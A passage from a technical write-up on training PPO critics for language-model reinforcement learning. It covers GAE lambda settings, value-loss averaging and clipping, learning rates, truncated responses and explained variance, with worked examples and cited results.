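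When $\lambda$ is below 1, an inaccurate critic can make training favour the worse action. Suppose a policy can begin an algebra problem with "factor", which leads to a correct answer 60 per cent of the time, or "expand", which does so 40 per cent of the time. Another 100 tokens follow either way. The critic wrongly ranks "expand" higher, giving 0.3 to every prefix after "factor" and 0.7 to every prefix after "expand". At $\lambda = 0.95$, the final residual has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, in the first token's advantage estimate. Before the baseline is subtracted, that estimate averages 0.302 for "factor" and 0.698 for "expand", so training pushes the policy towards "expand". At $\lambda = 1$, the same critic gives averages of 0.6 and 0.4, which match the true success rates.

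Small departures from $\lambda = 1$ can also matter in real training. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so that any failure would point to the training method. They used a variant of PPO that limits the change in each token's probability instead of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Training was stable at $\lambda = 1$ but became unstable at 0.99.

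### Separate lambdas for the policy and the critic

Using two values of $\lambda$ is still reasonable, but for a different reason. Once the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1, the bias depends on how accurate the critic is, so the critic should learn from whichever targets make it most accurate. Yuan and colleagues call this decoupled GAE, with $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets and a lower value, such as 0.95, for the policy's advantages.

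They argue for $\lambda = 1$ in the targets because the final reward otherwise fades as it passes back to earlier tokens. At 0.95, less than 1 per cent of the final residual survives beyond about 90 tokens. If a 1,000-token response earns 1 while the critic predicts 0.5 throughout, the target at the first token is 0.5 to many decimal places, and the critic learns almost nothing there from the success. Over many updates the information can reach earlier tokens as later predictions improve, but the policy changes during those updates. With $\lambda = 1$, the target is 1 immediately. In the short summaries that Hugging Face trained on, the usual setting of 0.95 did much less harm, since even the first of 53 tokens keeps about 7 per cent of the final residual.

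In 2015, before this arrangement had a name, Schulman and colleagues trained their value functions on full returns while using a lower $\lambda$ for the policy. They also tried bootstrapped targets and noticed no difference, probably because rewards were frequent, so a target built from the next few dozen steps already contained plenty of real reward.

For language models, Yuan and colleagues kept the critic's $\lambda$ at 1 and varied the policy's. The verifier gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They used no KL penalty and a context of 8,000 tokens. The main test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. They also tested on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Scores are percentages correct on a single attempt.

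| Policy's λ | AIME | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| 1.0 | 29.4 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

Some bootstrapping clearly helped here. The difference between 0.95 and 0.99 is too small to mean much, and Yuan and colleagues recommend any value of at least 0.95 but below 1. The result at 0.95 is striking because, in a response of several thousand tokens, almost none of the final reward reaches the early tokens directly. Nearly all of their training signal had to come from changes in the critic's predictions, so the critic must have learned something useful about unfinished reasoning. It had the benefit of being trained before the policy began to change.

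The sweep is weaker evidence for the other half of the idea, the full-return targets. In a separate table, VC-PPO "w/o Decoupled-GAE" scores 29.4 on AIME and 46.9 on GPQA, the same as the $\lambda = 1$ row above. The scores over 32 attempts at AIME also match, and only Codeforces differs, at 9.9. Setting $\lambda = 1$ for both networks is one way of not decoupling them, so the two rows may well come from the same run. If so, the drop from 41.9 is due to using $\lambda = 1$ for the policy and is not evidence about bootstrapped targets for the critic.

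Qi and colleagues tested the targets more directly by holding the policy's $\lambda$ at 0.99 and raising only the critic's from 0.99 to 1. Rewards became more stable and rose faster.

The sweep also skips the values between 0.99 and 1, which differ greatly in how much of the final reward reaches the first token. Over 8,192 tokens, 0.99 leaves effectively none of it and 1 leaves all of it. *Le Critique* (2026) tried 0.999888, which leaves about 40 per cent at that length. On a collection of reasoning tasks, this setting did significantly better than 1.0, averaged over two runs, both for an ordinary critic and for one that saw extra information.

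### Fitting lambda to the length of the response

Any fixed $\lambda$ treats short and long responses very differently. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, set it separately for each response. The weights in GAE add up to roughly $1/(1-\lambda)$, and they made this sum proportional to the response length $l$:

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha l \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

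They used $\alpha = 0.05$, so the effective horizon of GAE is about 5 per cent of the response length. This makes $\lambda$ 0.8 at 100 tokens, 0.95 (a common default) at 400, 0.98 at 1,000 and 0.998 at 10,000.

The formula gives a negative $\lambda$ for responses shorter than 20 tokens. At 10 tokens, $\lambda$ is −1, and the recursion would subtract each token's advantage from the previous token's. Wei and colleagues, who use the same rule with other values of $\alpha$, set $\lambda$ to 0 when the formula gives a negative value. The problem rarely comes up when training on long reasoning, but a library that also trains on one-line answers needs this safeguard.

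The final residual reaches the first token with weight $\lambda^{l-1}$. For a long response,

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}\Big)^{l-1} \approx e^{-1/\alpha}$$

so the weight hardly depends on length. With $\alpha = 0.05$ it is $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths. This doesn't fit very well with the reason given for the rule. *VAPO* objects to a fixed 0.95 because $0.95^{100}$ is about 0.006, which is "effectively zero", but its own setting leaves far less than that at the first token. What the rule does change is how much of a long response feels the final reward. In a 10,000-token response, a fixed 0.95 passes at least 1 per cent of the final residual to only the last 90 tokens or so. The adaptive rule passes that much to roughly the last 2,300. Earlier tokens still depend on the critic.

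Later work mostly chose a much larger $\alpha$:

| Source | α | Final residual's weight at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| *VAPO* | 0.05 | 0.000000002 |
| Wei and colleagues, heaviest bootstrapping | 0.1 | 0.000045 |
| Qi and colleagues | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Wei and colleagues, middle setting | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| *Le Critique*, equivalent at 8,192 tokens | 1.09 | 0.40 |
| Wei and colleagues, lightest bootstrapping | 1.5 | 0.51 |

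Qi and colleagues compared the rule with fixed values on their small set of problems. A fixed value of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but its score on the 2025 AIME fell after an early peak. A fixed value of 1 avoided the fall but learned more slowly. The adaptive rule with $\alpha = 0.4$ gave the best compromise. Nobody has shown that this formula is optimal. In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, Shao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) call it a heuristic that may be sensitive to $\alpha$, though they ran no experiments.

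### VAPO and its ablations

The length-adaptive rule was one of seven changes that *VAPO* made to PPO. The policy was again a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this time without prior supervised fine-tuning. The critic started from a reward model and used twice the policy's learning rate so that it could keep up with the policy. Ordinary PPO scored 5 on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, and its responses shrank until they contained no reasoning. With all seven changes, PPO scored 60. DAPO, a strong critic-free method, scored 50 on the same base model.

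An ablation removes one component at a time and trains again:

| Change removed | What it does | AIME 2024 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Value pretraining | Trains the critic for 50 steps before the policy moves | 11 |
| Decoupled GAE | Gives the critic full-return targets | 33 |
| Length-adaptive GAE | Sets the policy's λ from the response length | 45 |
| Higher upper clip | Raises PPO's upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, so unlikely tokens can gain more probability | 46 |
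| Token-level loss | Weights every token equally, instead of every response | 53 |
| Positive-example loss | Adds direct imitation of correct responses, with a weight of 0.1 | 54 |
| Group sampling | Samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, instead of one to each of 8,192 | 55 |
| None (full VAPO) | | 60 |

The three largest drops all come from changes to the critic or to GAE. The 27-point drop without decoupling is also better evidence for full-return targets than VC-PPO's table, because *VAPO* attributes it to the reward decaying as it propagates back to earlier tokens, which can't happen if both networks use $\lambda = 1$.

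The seven drops add up to 123 points, but the full system gains only 55 over PPO, so the components' effects must depend on each other. Three runs of the full system all peaked at 60 or 61, so the large drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The ablated versions were each run only once, so the order of the last three rows could easily be due to chance.

The adaptive rule's 15-point gain over the alternative was measured only in this system, with this critic and a single value of $\alpha$. A well-chosen fixed $\lambda$, such as 0.998 for responses that usually run to 10,000 tokens, might have recovered much of the difference.

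### Normalising the advantages

Many implementations rescale the advantages before the policy update. They subtract the mean $\mu$ over all response tokens in the batch and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\tilde{A}_t = \frac{\hat{A}_t - \mu}{\sigma + 10^{-8}}$$

The tiny constant prevents division by zero. Practitioners also call this whitening. OpenAI's 2019 code did it in every minibatch, according to Hugging Face.

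The main purpose of normalising advantages is to keep the size of the policy gradient steady. Lambert points out that a batch with uniformly high or low rewards can otherwise produce an outsized gradient. The scale of a reward model is also arbitrary. Doubling all its scores doubles the advantages once the critic has adjusted, and normalisation cancels the change. Common optimisers already do this partly. Wei and colleagues note that AdamW's updates barely depend on the overall size of the gradient. Such optimisers compensate less well for swings between batches because they scale their steps by a running average of gradient size.

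Subtracting the mean advantage, even on its own, corrects a constant error in the critic. When advantages are computed from full returns and the critic is right on average, they already average about zero. If the critic is 0.2 too high everywhere, they average about −0.2, and subtracting the mean removes that error.

Normalisation can also change the signs of advantages. The four advantages at $\lambda = 1$ in the worked example were 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3. If they were the whole batch, normalisation would turn them into 0.17, −0.51, 1.52 and −1.18, and the update would push down the probabilities of two tokens in a correct response. A real batch mixes thousands of tokens from good and bad responses, so the effect is usually milder.

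The code has to compute the value targets before it normalises the advantages. If it added the old value to the normalised advantage, the first target in the example would be 0.67 instead of 1, and the critic would learn numbers that depend on the rest of the batch. The mean and standard deviation must also leave out prompt and padding tokens, whose zeros would distort both.

OpenAI's code also whitened the rewards before computing advantages. It subtracted the mean from each reward, divided by the standard deviation, and then added the mean back. In the summarisation runs, Hugging Face found that this made the summaries shorter and less often preferred. One possible cause is that whitening can add a small penalty for every extra token. It changes a reward of zero to $\mu(1 - 1/\sigma)$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are now the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. This is negative whenever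 the mean is positive and the standard deviation is below 1.

Advantage normalisation is still common, but Qi and colleagues drop it because it magnifies noise once the policy has little left to learn.

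## Defining and minimising the value loss

Once the code has computed the targets, training the critic is ordinary supervised learning. Take a batch of $N$ responses, where response $i$ has $T_i$ tokens and $\phi$ stands for the critic's weights. The usual value loss is half the average squared error over all response tokens:

$$L_V(\phi) = \frac{1}{2\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\big(V_\phi(s_{i,t})-\hat V_{i,t}\big)^2$$

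The factor of one half cancels the 2 that comes from differentiating the square. Some versions, including Zheng and colleagues', omit this factor, which only doubles the loss.

### Why one outcome per response is enough

Individual targets often look badly wrong. If the policy solves a problem 30 per cent of the time from some prefix, the correct value is 0.3, but a full-return target there is either 0 or 1. Squared error still leads to the right prediction. Write $\mu$ for the mean return from the prefix and $v$ for the critic's prediction. Then

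$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v-G)^2 \mid s\big] = (v-\mu)^2 + \text{Var}(G \mid s)$$

The cross term disappears because $G-\mu$ has mean zero. Only the first term depends on $v$, so the best prediction is $\mu$, which is the value. In the example, the expected squared error is 0.21 at a prediction of 0.3, 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.30 at 0.

So even a perfect critic has a squared error of 0.21 at this prefix, which comes from randomness in the outcome that no critic can predict. A falling value loss may therefore mean that the critic has improved, or only that the policy's results have become more predictable.

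Other losses have different minimisers. The median minimises absolute error, and it is 0 here, so the critic would predict 0 despite a 30 per cent chance of success. The Huber loss is squared for small errors and grows linearly for large ones, so its minimiser can fall between the median and the mean. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks. The Huber loss did worse than squared error on all five, whatever its threshold. For language models, *Start Classifying* (2026) replaces the regression with classification.

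A prefix deep inside a long response almost never occurs twice, so the critic usually trains on a single outcome for it and can approximate the mean outcome only by generalising across similar prefixes. This works best if the same performance gets the same target throughout training. *T1* scores an agent by dividing the number of tests it passes by a fixed 20. Dividing by the highest count in each batch would make the target for the same number of passed tests vary between batches.

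### Gradients in the head and the backbone

For a linear value head, $V = w \cdot h + b$, let $e = V - \hat V$ be the error at one token. The gradients of $\tfrac12 e^2$ are

$$\nabla_w = e\,h, \qquad \nabla_b = e, \qquad \nabla_h = e\,w$$

A new head usually has very small weights $w$, so at first little of the gradient reaches the backbone. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this imbalance in a 35-billion-parameter critic. The head had only 2,048 weights but accounted for over 99 per cent of the gradient's squared length during the first 10 updates.

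This could slow the backbone's training through gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds a threshold. If the head's part of the gradient is large enough to trigger clipping, the backbone's part shrinks too. With the common threshold of 1, clipping affected 99.7 per cent of updates during critic pretraining. Shen and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10, which reduced this to 12.5 per cent.

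However, the value loss ended at 0.20 with either threshold and also without clipping, probably because Adam-style optimisers are largely insensitive to the gradient's scale. The higher threshold seems harmless, but these runs don't show that it produces a better critic.

### Masking and averaging

The loss covers only predictions about tokens that the policy generated. A mask leaves out padding, most of the prompt and, for agents, any text that a tool returned. The prediction at the last prompt token is kept because it is $V(s_1)$. The critic still receives the whole prompt and the tool output as input. *PPOLoss* in PyTorch's torchtune library takes separate masks for the policy loss and the value loss, so a response can train one network without training the other.

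The code must also choose how to average. Lambert gives an example with two responses, one of 5 tokens whose losses total 14 and one of 10 tokens whose losses total 19:

| Averaging | Calculation | Result | Weight of a short-response token relative to a long-response token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | (14 + 19) / 15 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Per response | (14/5 + 19/10) / 2 | 2.35 | 2 |
| By a fixed length of 10 | (14/10 + 19/10) / 2 | 1.65 | 1 |

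Most of the debate about how to average the loss concerns the policy loss. *ARLArena* (2026) explains that averaging per token gives long responses more total weight, while averaging per response rewards short correct responses more strongly and penalises long wrong ones less. *VAPO* averages the policy loss per token because faults in long responses might otherwise get too little correction, and training could collapse.

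For the critic, averaging per response has a more serious flaw, because it changes the value that minimises the loss. Suppose half the responses to a prompt are 100 tokens long and correct, and the other half are 900 tokens long and wrong. The value at the prompt is 0.5. Averaging per response multiplies the prompt's squared error by 1/100 in the correct responses and by 1/900 in the wrong ones, so the best prediction becomes

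$$\frac{1/100}{1/100+1/900} = 0.9$$

The critic would greatly overestimate the prompt's value, and more data would not correct this. A weight that depends only on the prefix doesn't shift the target, because it scales the loss equally for every outcome from that prefix. But the target can shift if the weight depends on what happens after the prefix, as it does with response length, which isn't known until the response ends.

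Averaging the loss per token or dividing it by a fixed length avoids this. Wei and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) all average the critic's loss per token. But if the only reward is the final score and $\lambda = 1$, a 10,000-token response supplies 10,000 copies of one outcome, so a few long responses can dominate a batch. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) applies the loss to only a few well-separated positions in each response.

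Code can also introduce per-response averaging unintentionally. To save memory, code often splits a batch into micro-batches and adds up their gradients. If it averages the loss over the tokens in each micro-batch and then averages the results, micro-batches of one response each give the 0.9 from the example again. Dividing each micro-batch's summed loss by the total token count of the whole batch prevents this.

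### Value clipping

Many PPO implementations also limit how much one batch can change a prediction. Let $V_{\text{old}}$ be the prediction before the update and $\epsilon_v$ the permitted change. The code computes a clipped prediction and uses whichever error is larger:

$$V_{\text{clip}} = V_{\text{old}} + \text{clip}(V - V_{\text{old}},\, -\epsilon_v,\, \epsilon_v)$$

$$\ell = \tfrac12 \max\big((V-\hat V)^2,\ (V_{\text{clip}}-\hat V)^2\big)$$

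Take an old value of 0.3, a target of 1 and a range of 0.2. Leaving out the half, the errors are:

| New value | Clipped value | Unclipped error | Clipped error | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.81 | Raises the value |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.36 | Raises the value |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.25 | None |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.25 | None |
| 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.25 | Lowers the value |

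At 0.6 the clipped error is larger, and it stays at 0.25 if the new value changes slightly, so the gradient is zero. At 0.0 the prediction has moved away from the target, and using the larger error keeps the full gradient that corrects the prediction.

A token's value can still move past the clip limit. In this example the token contributes no gradient between 0.5 and 1.5, but updates for other tokens change the same weights and can move its value. Clipping also has no effect on the first optimiser step for a batch, because the new and old values are still equal. Zhou and colleagues' PPO baseline, for instance, has a clip range of 0.2 but takes only one critic step per batch, so clipping never affects its training.

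Hugging Face traces the value clipping in OpenAI's 2019 language-model code to OpenAI's original PPO code. The 2017 PPO paper doesn't mention value clipping. Evidence that it helps is weak. In the robot study, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it hurt performance at every threshold they tried. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020) found that combining it with policy clipping improved results on some of six game maps. The paper mentions one possible explanation, that value clipping helps only when the critic's estimates are very noisy.

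Those experiments used networks much smaller than language models, and people who train language models differ on whether to clip values. *T1* does, as do Shen and colleagues, but Wei and colleagues do not. NVIDIA leaves clipping off by default in NeMo RL but sets a clipping range of 0.2 in its reference recipe. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report a run that isolates the effect of clipping. Given the robot results, leaving it off seems a reasonable default.

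Anyone who clips the value loss has to choose a range that suits the reward scale. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* points out that the policy's clip limits a ratio, which has no units, while the value clip limits an absolute change in value. A range of 0.2 is a fifth of the scale for rewards of 0 and 1, and a tenth for rewards of −1 and +1. NVIDIA's recipe converts 0/1 rewards to −1/+1 and keeps 0.2, so its clip is twice as strict as it would be with the original rewards. For a reward model that scores from −4 to 4, 0.2 is a fortieth of the scale, and a critic that started 4 points too low might need about 20 batches to correct the error.

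### Loss coefficients and learning rates

If the value head shares the policy's backbone, one optimiser usually minimises a combined loss, $L_\pi + c\,L_V$. The coefficient $c$ controls how strongly value errors change the shared weights. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.ppo* adds the two losses with a default $c$ of 0.1. Its value loss includes a factor of one half, so the effective coefficient on the squared error is 0.05.

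A suitable $c$ also depends on the reward scale. If every reward doubles and the critic's predictions double too, the value loss quadruples but the normalised advantages stay the same. $c$ would then have to be divided by four to keep the same balance between the policy and value losses.

A separate critic can have its own optimiser, which makes the coefficient much less important. NeMo RL still has one, with a default of 1.0 and a value of 0.4 in the recipe. Since it uses Adam, the difference should be small, except that a smaller loss is less likely to trigger gradient clipping. The learning rate matters more, and most recipes set the critic's higher than the policy's:

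| Source | Policy's rate | Critic's rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| Wei and colleagues, mathematics | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 |
| Wei and colleagues, computer-terminal tasks | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 |
| Shen and colleagues | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
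| *T1* | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 15 |

*VAPO* set the critic's learning rate to twice the actor's. According to *T1*, the critic can tolerate larger steps because it is fitting known targets instead of changing the behaviour that produces the data.

*Limite 1B* (2026) is an exception, with a critic learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, half the policy's. The ratio alone can mislead, because the critic's rate was quite ordinary while the policy's was 10 times the usual 10⁻⁶. The critic also took two updates for every policy update.

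Speeding up the critic doesn't necessarily improve the policy. In test runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, *T1* raised the ratio from 10 to 20, and the critic's explained variance, the share of variation in the targets that its predictions account for, rose from −39 to +0.11. A negative value means subtracting the predictions adds noise instead of removing it. Despite the critic's improvement, the policy's reward stayed flat.

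### Epochs, minibatches and frozen values

An epoch is one pass through the batch, and a minibatch is the part of the batch that the optimiser uses for one step. In Hugging Face's small illustration of OpenAI's loop, a batch of 8 responses is split into 2 minibatches of 4, and training runs for 4 epochs, which gives 8 optimiser steps. The illustration also splits each minibatch into micro-batches of 2 to save memory, which doesn't add optimiser steps.

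Extra epochs let the critic learn more from each batch, but with one outcome per response it can start memorising which responses succeeded. Its predictions for those responses then move towards 0 and 1, while its predictions for new ones may get worse. Most recent recipes make few passes over each batch. Qi and colleagues take four steps in a single epoch of 1,024 responses. Shen and colleagues use two epochs for the critic and one for the policy. Wei and colleagues tried one and two critic epochs and settled on one. NVIDIA's example uses more, with four epochs for both networks.

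The old values must stay fixed throughout these steps, because the advantages depend on them and the clipping range is centred on them. If the code recomputed them after every step, the clipping range would move with the critic and no longer limit the critic's total change on the batch.

Once the old values are stored, a separate critic and policy can be updated in either order with the same result, because neither update uses the other network's new weights. *T1* and NeMo RL train the critic first, while Zheng and colleagues' pseudocode updates the policy first.

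### Truncated responses

Training imposes a maximum response length, and some responses reach it before giving an answer. Their low scores may reflect the length limit more than the quality of the reasoning, so several critic-free methods exclude truncated responses from the policy update, a practice called overlong filtering. Zhou and colleagues studied what happens in PPO when the critic's update also excludes these responses.

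The filter is a weight of 0 or 1 that depends on how the response ended, so it changes the critic's target from $\mathbb{E}[R \mid s]$ to $\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, C]$, where $C$ is the event that the response finishes. The new target is the average reward from $s$ among finished responses.

Suppose a policy finishes 20 per cent of its responses to a prompt, gets 90 per cent of those right, and scores 0 on the rest. The true value at the prompt is 0.18, but the filtered critic learns 0.9. If the policy later finishes only 10 per cent but gets all of those right, the average reward among finished responses rises to 1.0, while the overall average falls to 0.10.

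The derivation shows that training can favour exactly this change. To keep it short, Zhou and colleagues treat a whole response $\tau$ as a single action. For one prompt, the expected reward among finished responses is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \frac{\sum_{\tau \in C}\pi_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)}{P_\theta(C)}$$

The quotient rule gives

$$\nabla\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau) \mid C] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]\,\nabla\log P_\theta(C)$$

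Since $\nabla\log P_\theta(C) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau) \mid C]$, the two terms combine into

$$\nabla\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-\mathbb{E}[R \mid C])\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau) \mid C\big]$$

The right-hand side is the policy gradient when neither network is trained on truncated responses and the critic is accurate. Training then increases the reward among finished responses but does not directly encourage the policy to finish more often. The identity may not hold exactly when each token has its own baseline, but the critic's targets shift in the same way.

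The remedy is to filter only the policy's data and train the critic on everything. Its average prediction is then $\mathbb{E}[R]$, and the policy gradient becomes

$$\nabla\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + \big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]-\mathbb{E}[R]\big)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(C)$$

When finished responses score better than average, the extra term makes finishing more likely. In the example, finished responses get an average advantage of 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72, whereas the filtered critic would give them an average of zero. The level of the baseline normally has no effect on the average gradient, but this holds only when the average includes every response the policy might write, and the filter removes some of them. The update is still biased, although the bias shrinks to zero as truncation becomes rare.

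Zhou and colleagues compared the options on open-ended programming problems with graded scores. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 200 problems, with 512 responses per batch and a limit of 32,768 tokens. For the first 30 steps, they trained only the critic.

| Truncated responses left out of | What happened |
|---|---|
| Neither network's data | Reward collapsed repeatedly |
| Both networks' data | Truncation approached 100 per cent; reward rose among finished responses but stayed low overall |
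| The policy's data only | Highest overall reward and less truncation, but a sharp setback near step 160 |

This matches the derivation closely. In mathematics training, filtering both networks' data also led to more truncation and lower scores. But runs that filtered only the policy's data eventually collapsed there too, so this approach can't be a complete solution.

### Prompts with noisy outcomes

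Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the remaining instability to differences in noise between prompts. They combine the head's gradient, $e\,h$, with the earlier split of the squared error. At prefix $s$, with the final reward as the target, the expected squared size of the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_w\|^2 \mid s\big] = \|h\|^2\Big[\underbrace{(V(s)-\mathbb{E}[R \mid s])^2}_{\text{prediction error}}+\underbrace{\text{Var}(R \mid s)}_{\text{return noise}}\Big]$$

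If a prompt succeeds half the time and the critic's estimate is off by 0.1, the prediction error contributes 0.01 to the expected squared error and the noise contributes 0.25. The noise averages out over enough data, but it can dominate the update in a single batch. Graded rewards can make prompts differ even more. For instance, when the task is to speed up GPU programs, some programs allow almost no speedup over a good baseline and others allow more than a hundredfold.

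EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its returns, $\hat\sigma(s)$, estimated from 16 or 32 responses to that prompt:

$$w(s) \propto \frac{1}{\max\{\hat\sigma(s),\varepsilon\}}$$

The code then scales the weights to average 1 over the batch. When the weighted gradient is squared, the noise term is roughly the same for every prompt. The floor $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when every response in a group gets the same score. For 0/1 rewards and 16 responses, the suggested floor is 0.125, which gives such a group about twice the weight of a group with one success.

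In principle this weight does not bias the critic, because the true standard deviation depends only on the prompt. But the standard deviation is estimated from the same responses that supply the targets. For a prompt with a 5 per cent success rate, there is a 44 per cent chance that all 16 responses fail, and the groups where this happens get the largest weight. Across all possible groups, this weighting lowers the critic's best prediction from 0.05 to about 0.03. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the group can introduce bias, but report that it works well in practice.

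They checked the noise explanation by measuring the critic gradient from each of 512 responses at steps 30, 60 and 90. On the programming tasks, prompts with more variable returns produced larger gradients, and this relationship was stronger at the later steps. The weights largely removed it. The effect was less consistent in mathematics, and some very large gradients remained in both settings.

EasyPPO limits the effect of these outliers by splitting the critic's batch of 512 responses into four minibatches. When one extreme response triggers gradient clipping, it then shrinks the gradient contributions of only the 127 other responses in its minibatch, rather than all 511 others in the batch. However, smaller minibatches average away less noise. In tests with 1 to 16 minibatches, using more minibatches raised explained variance to zero sooner, but four and eight gave the best critics later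 on.

### Results with EasyPPO

Zhou and colleagues tested the full method on three tasks. FrontierCS contains open-ended programming problems, AIME24 uses problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, and Search-R1 trains a model to answer questions over several rounds of searching. Each score is a run's best validation result, out of 100. HL-Gauss PPO uses a classification critic.

| Method | FrontierCS | AIME24 | Search-R1 |
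|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, filtering only the policy's data | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| *VAPO*, without its imitation loss | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

The relative gains over PPO are 14.89, 2.28 and 9.47 per cent. Each method was run only once per task, and EasyPPO led the next-best method by 0.9 to 1.5 points, so chance could explain some of the ranking.

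The evidence for stability is stronger. EasyPPO was the only method that did not collapse on any task. On Search-R1, the scores of three of the four competing methods eventually fell to almost zero on all seven test sets. Zhou and colleagues also ran EasyPPO and the policy-only filter on FrontierCS with three critic initialisations each. None of the EasyPPO runs collapsed, but two of the three runs with the policy-only filter did.

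EasyPPO's critic takes four steps per batch, while the critics in the comparison methods take one, so the extra training could explain some of the gain, but it doesn't seem to explain the stability. In a separate test on FrontierCS, the noise weights kept training stable with either one or four critic steps. Without the weights, the one-step run dropped and then recovered, while the four-step run collapsed and never recovered.

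## Measuring whether the critic predicts well

The value loss alone is a poor guide to how well a critic predicts, because it combines the critic's errors with randomness in the outcomes. But it is the easiest number to watch during training, and some tools report little else about the critic. The metrics Hugging Face lists for TRL's PPO trainer include the average value loss and the share of value updates affected by clipping, but not explained variance.

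### The noise floor

If the reward is 0 or 1 and the policy succeeds from a prefix with probability $p$, even a perfect critic has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$, the variance of the outcome. This minimum error is 0.25 at a success rate of 50 per cent, 0.09 at 90 or 10 per cent, and about 0.01 at 99 per cent.

The value loss can fall simply because the policy's average success rate has changed, though in a log this looks like the critic learning to assess individual problems. If all prompts are equally hard and the critic predicts the average success rate for each one, its loss at the prompt falls from 0.25 to 0.09 when training raises that rate from 50 to 90 per cent. The loss can also rise when nothing is wrong. If success on hard problems climbs from 5 to 50 per cent, even a perfect critic's loss at the prompt rises from about 0.05 to 0.25.

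The critic has more to learn when the prompts include both easy and hard ones. Suppose the policy solves half the prompts 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time. Half of all responses succeed, so a critic that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The lowest possible loss at the prompt is 0.09 for both kinds, so a perfect critic reduces the loss by 0.16, or 64 per cent. The largest possible percentage reduction is usually higher at later prefixes, because a partial answer gives more information about how the response will end.

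### Explained variance

Explained variance compares the variance of the critic's errors with the variance of its targets:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}\big(\hat V_t - V(s_t)\big)}{\text{Var}(\hat V_t)}$$

If a critic predicts 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for four prefixes with targets 1, 1, 0 and 0, its errors are 0.2, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, and their variance is 0.0725. The targets have a variance of 0.25, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.0725/0.25 = 0.71. In the example with easy and hard prompts, the highest possible explained variance at the prompt is 0.64, so a critic that scores 0.6 there is close to the maximum.

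At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's error is also the policy's advantage, so explained variance measures how much noise the critic removes from the advantages, as *Le Critique* explains. An explained variance of 0.71 means that the variance of the advantages is 71 per cent lower than with a constant baseline.

A critic that predicts the same number everywhere has an explained variance of 0, and one that adds noise scores below 0. Reversing the example critic's predictions to 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 would give −1.29. The −39 in *T1*'s test runs means the errors had 40 times the variance of the returns. When every response in a batch gets the same reward, the variance of the returns is zero, so explained variance is undefined because its denominator is zero.

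Explained variance ignores any error that is the same for every prediction. Adding 0.5 to all four predictions leaves it at 0.71, although two of them are now above 1. Some papers use squared errors instead of the variance of the errors, and the same change then lowers the result from 0.70 to −0.10. A calibration check also detects this error by grouping prefixes by predicted value and comparing each group's average prediction with its average reward.

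### Why zero is the dividing line

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, split explained variance into three quantities. Let $S$ be the variance of the true values across prefixes, $E$ the variance of the critic's errors about those true values, and $N$ the average noise in the outcomes. If the critic's errors are unrelated to the outcome noise, the variance of the returns is $S+N$ and the variance left after subtracting the critic is $E+N$. Then

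$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{E+N}{S+N} = \frac{S-E}{S+N}$$

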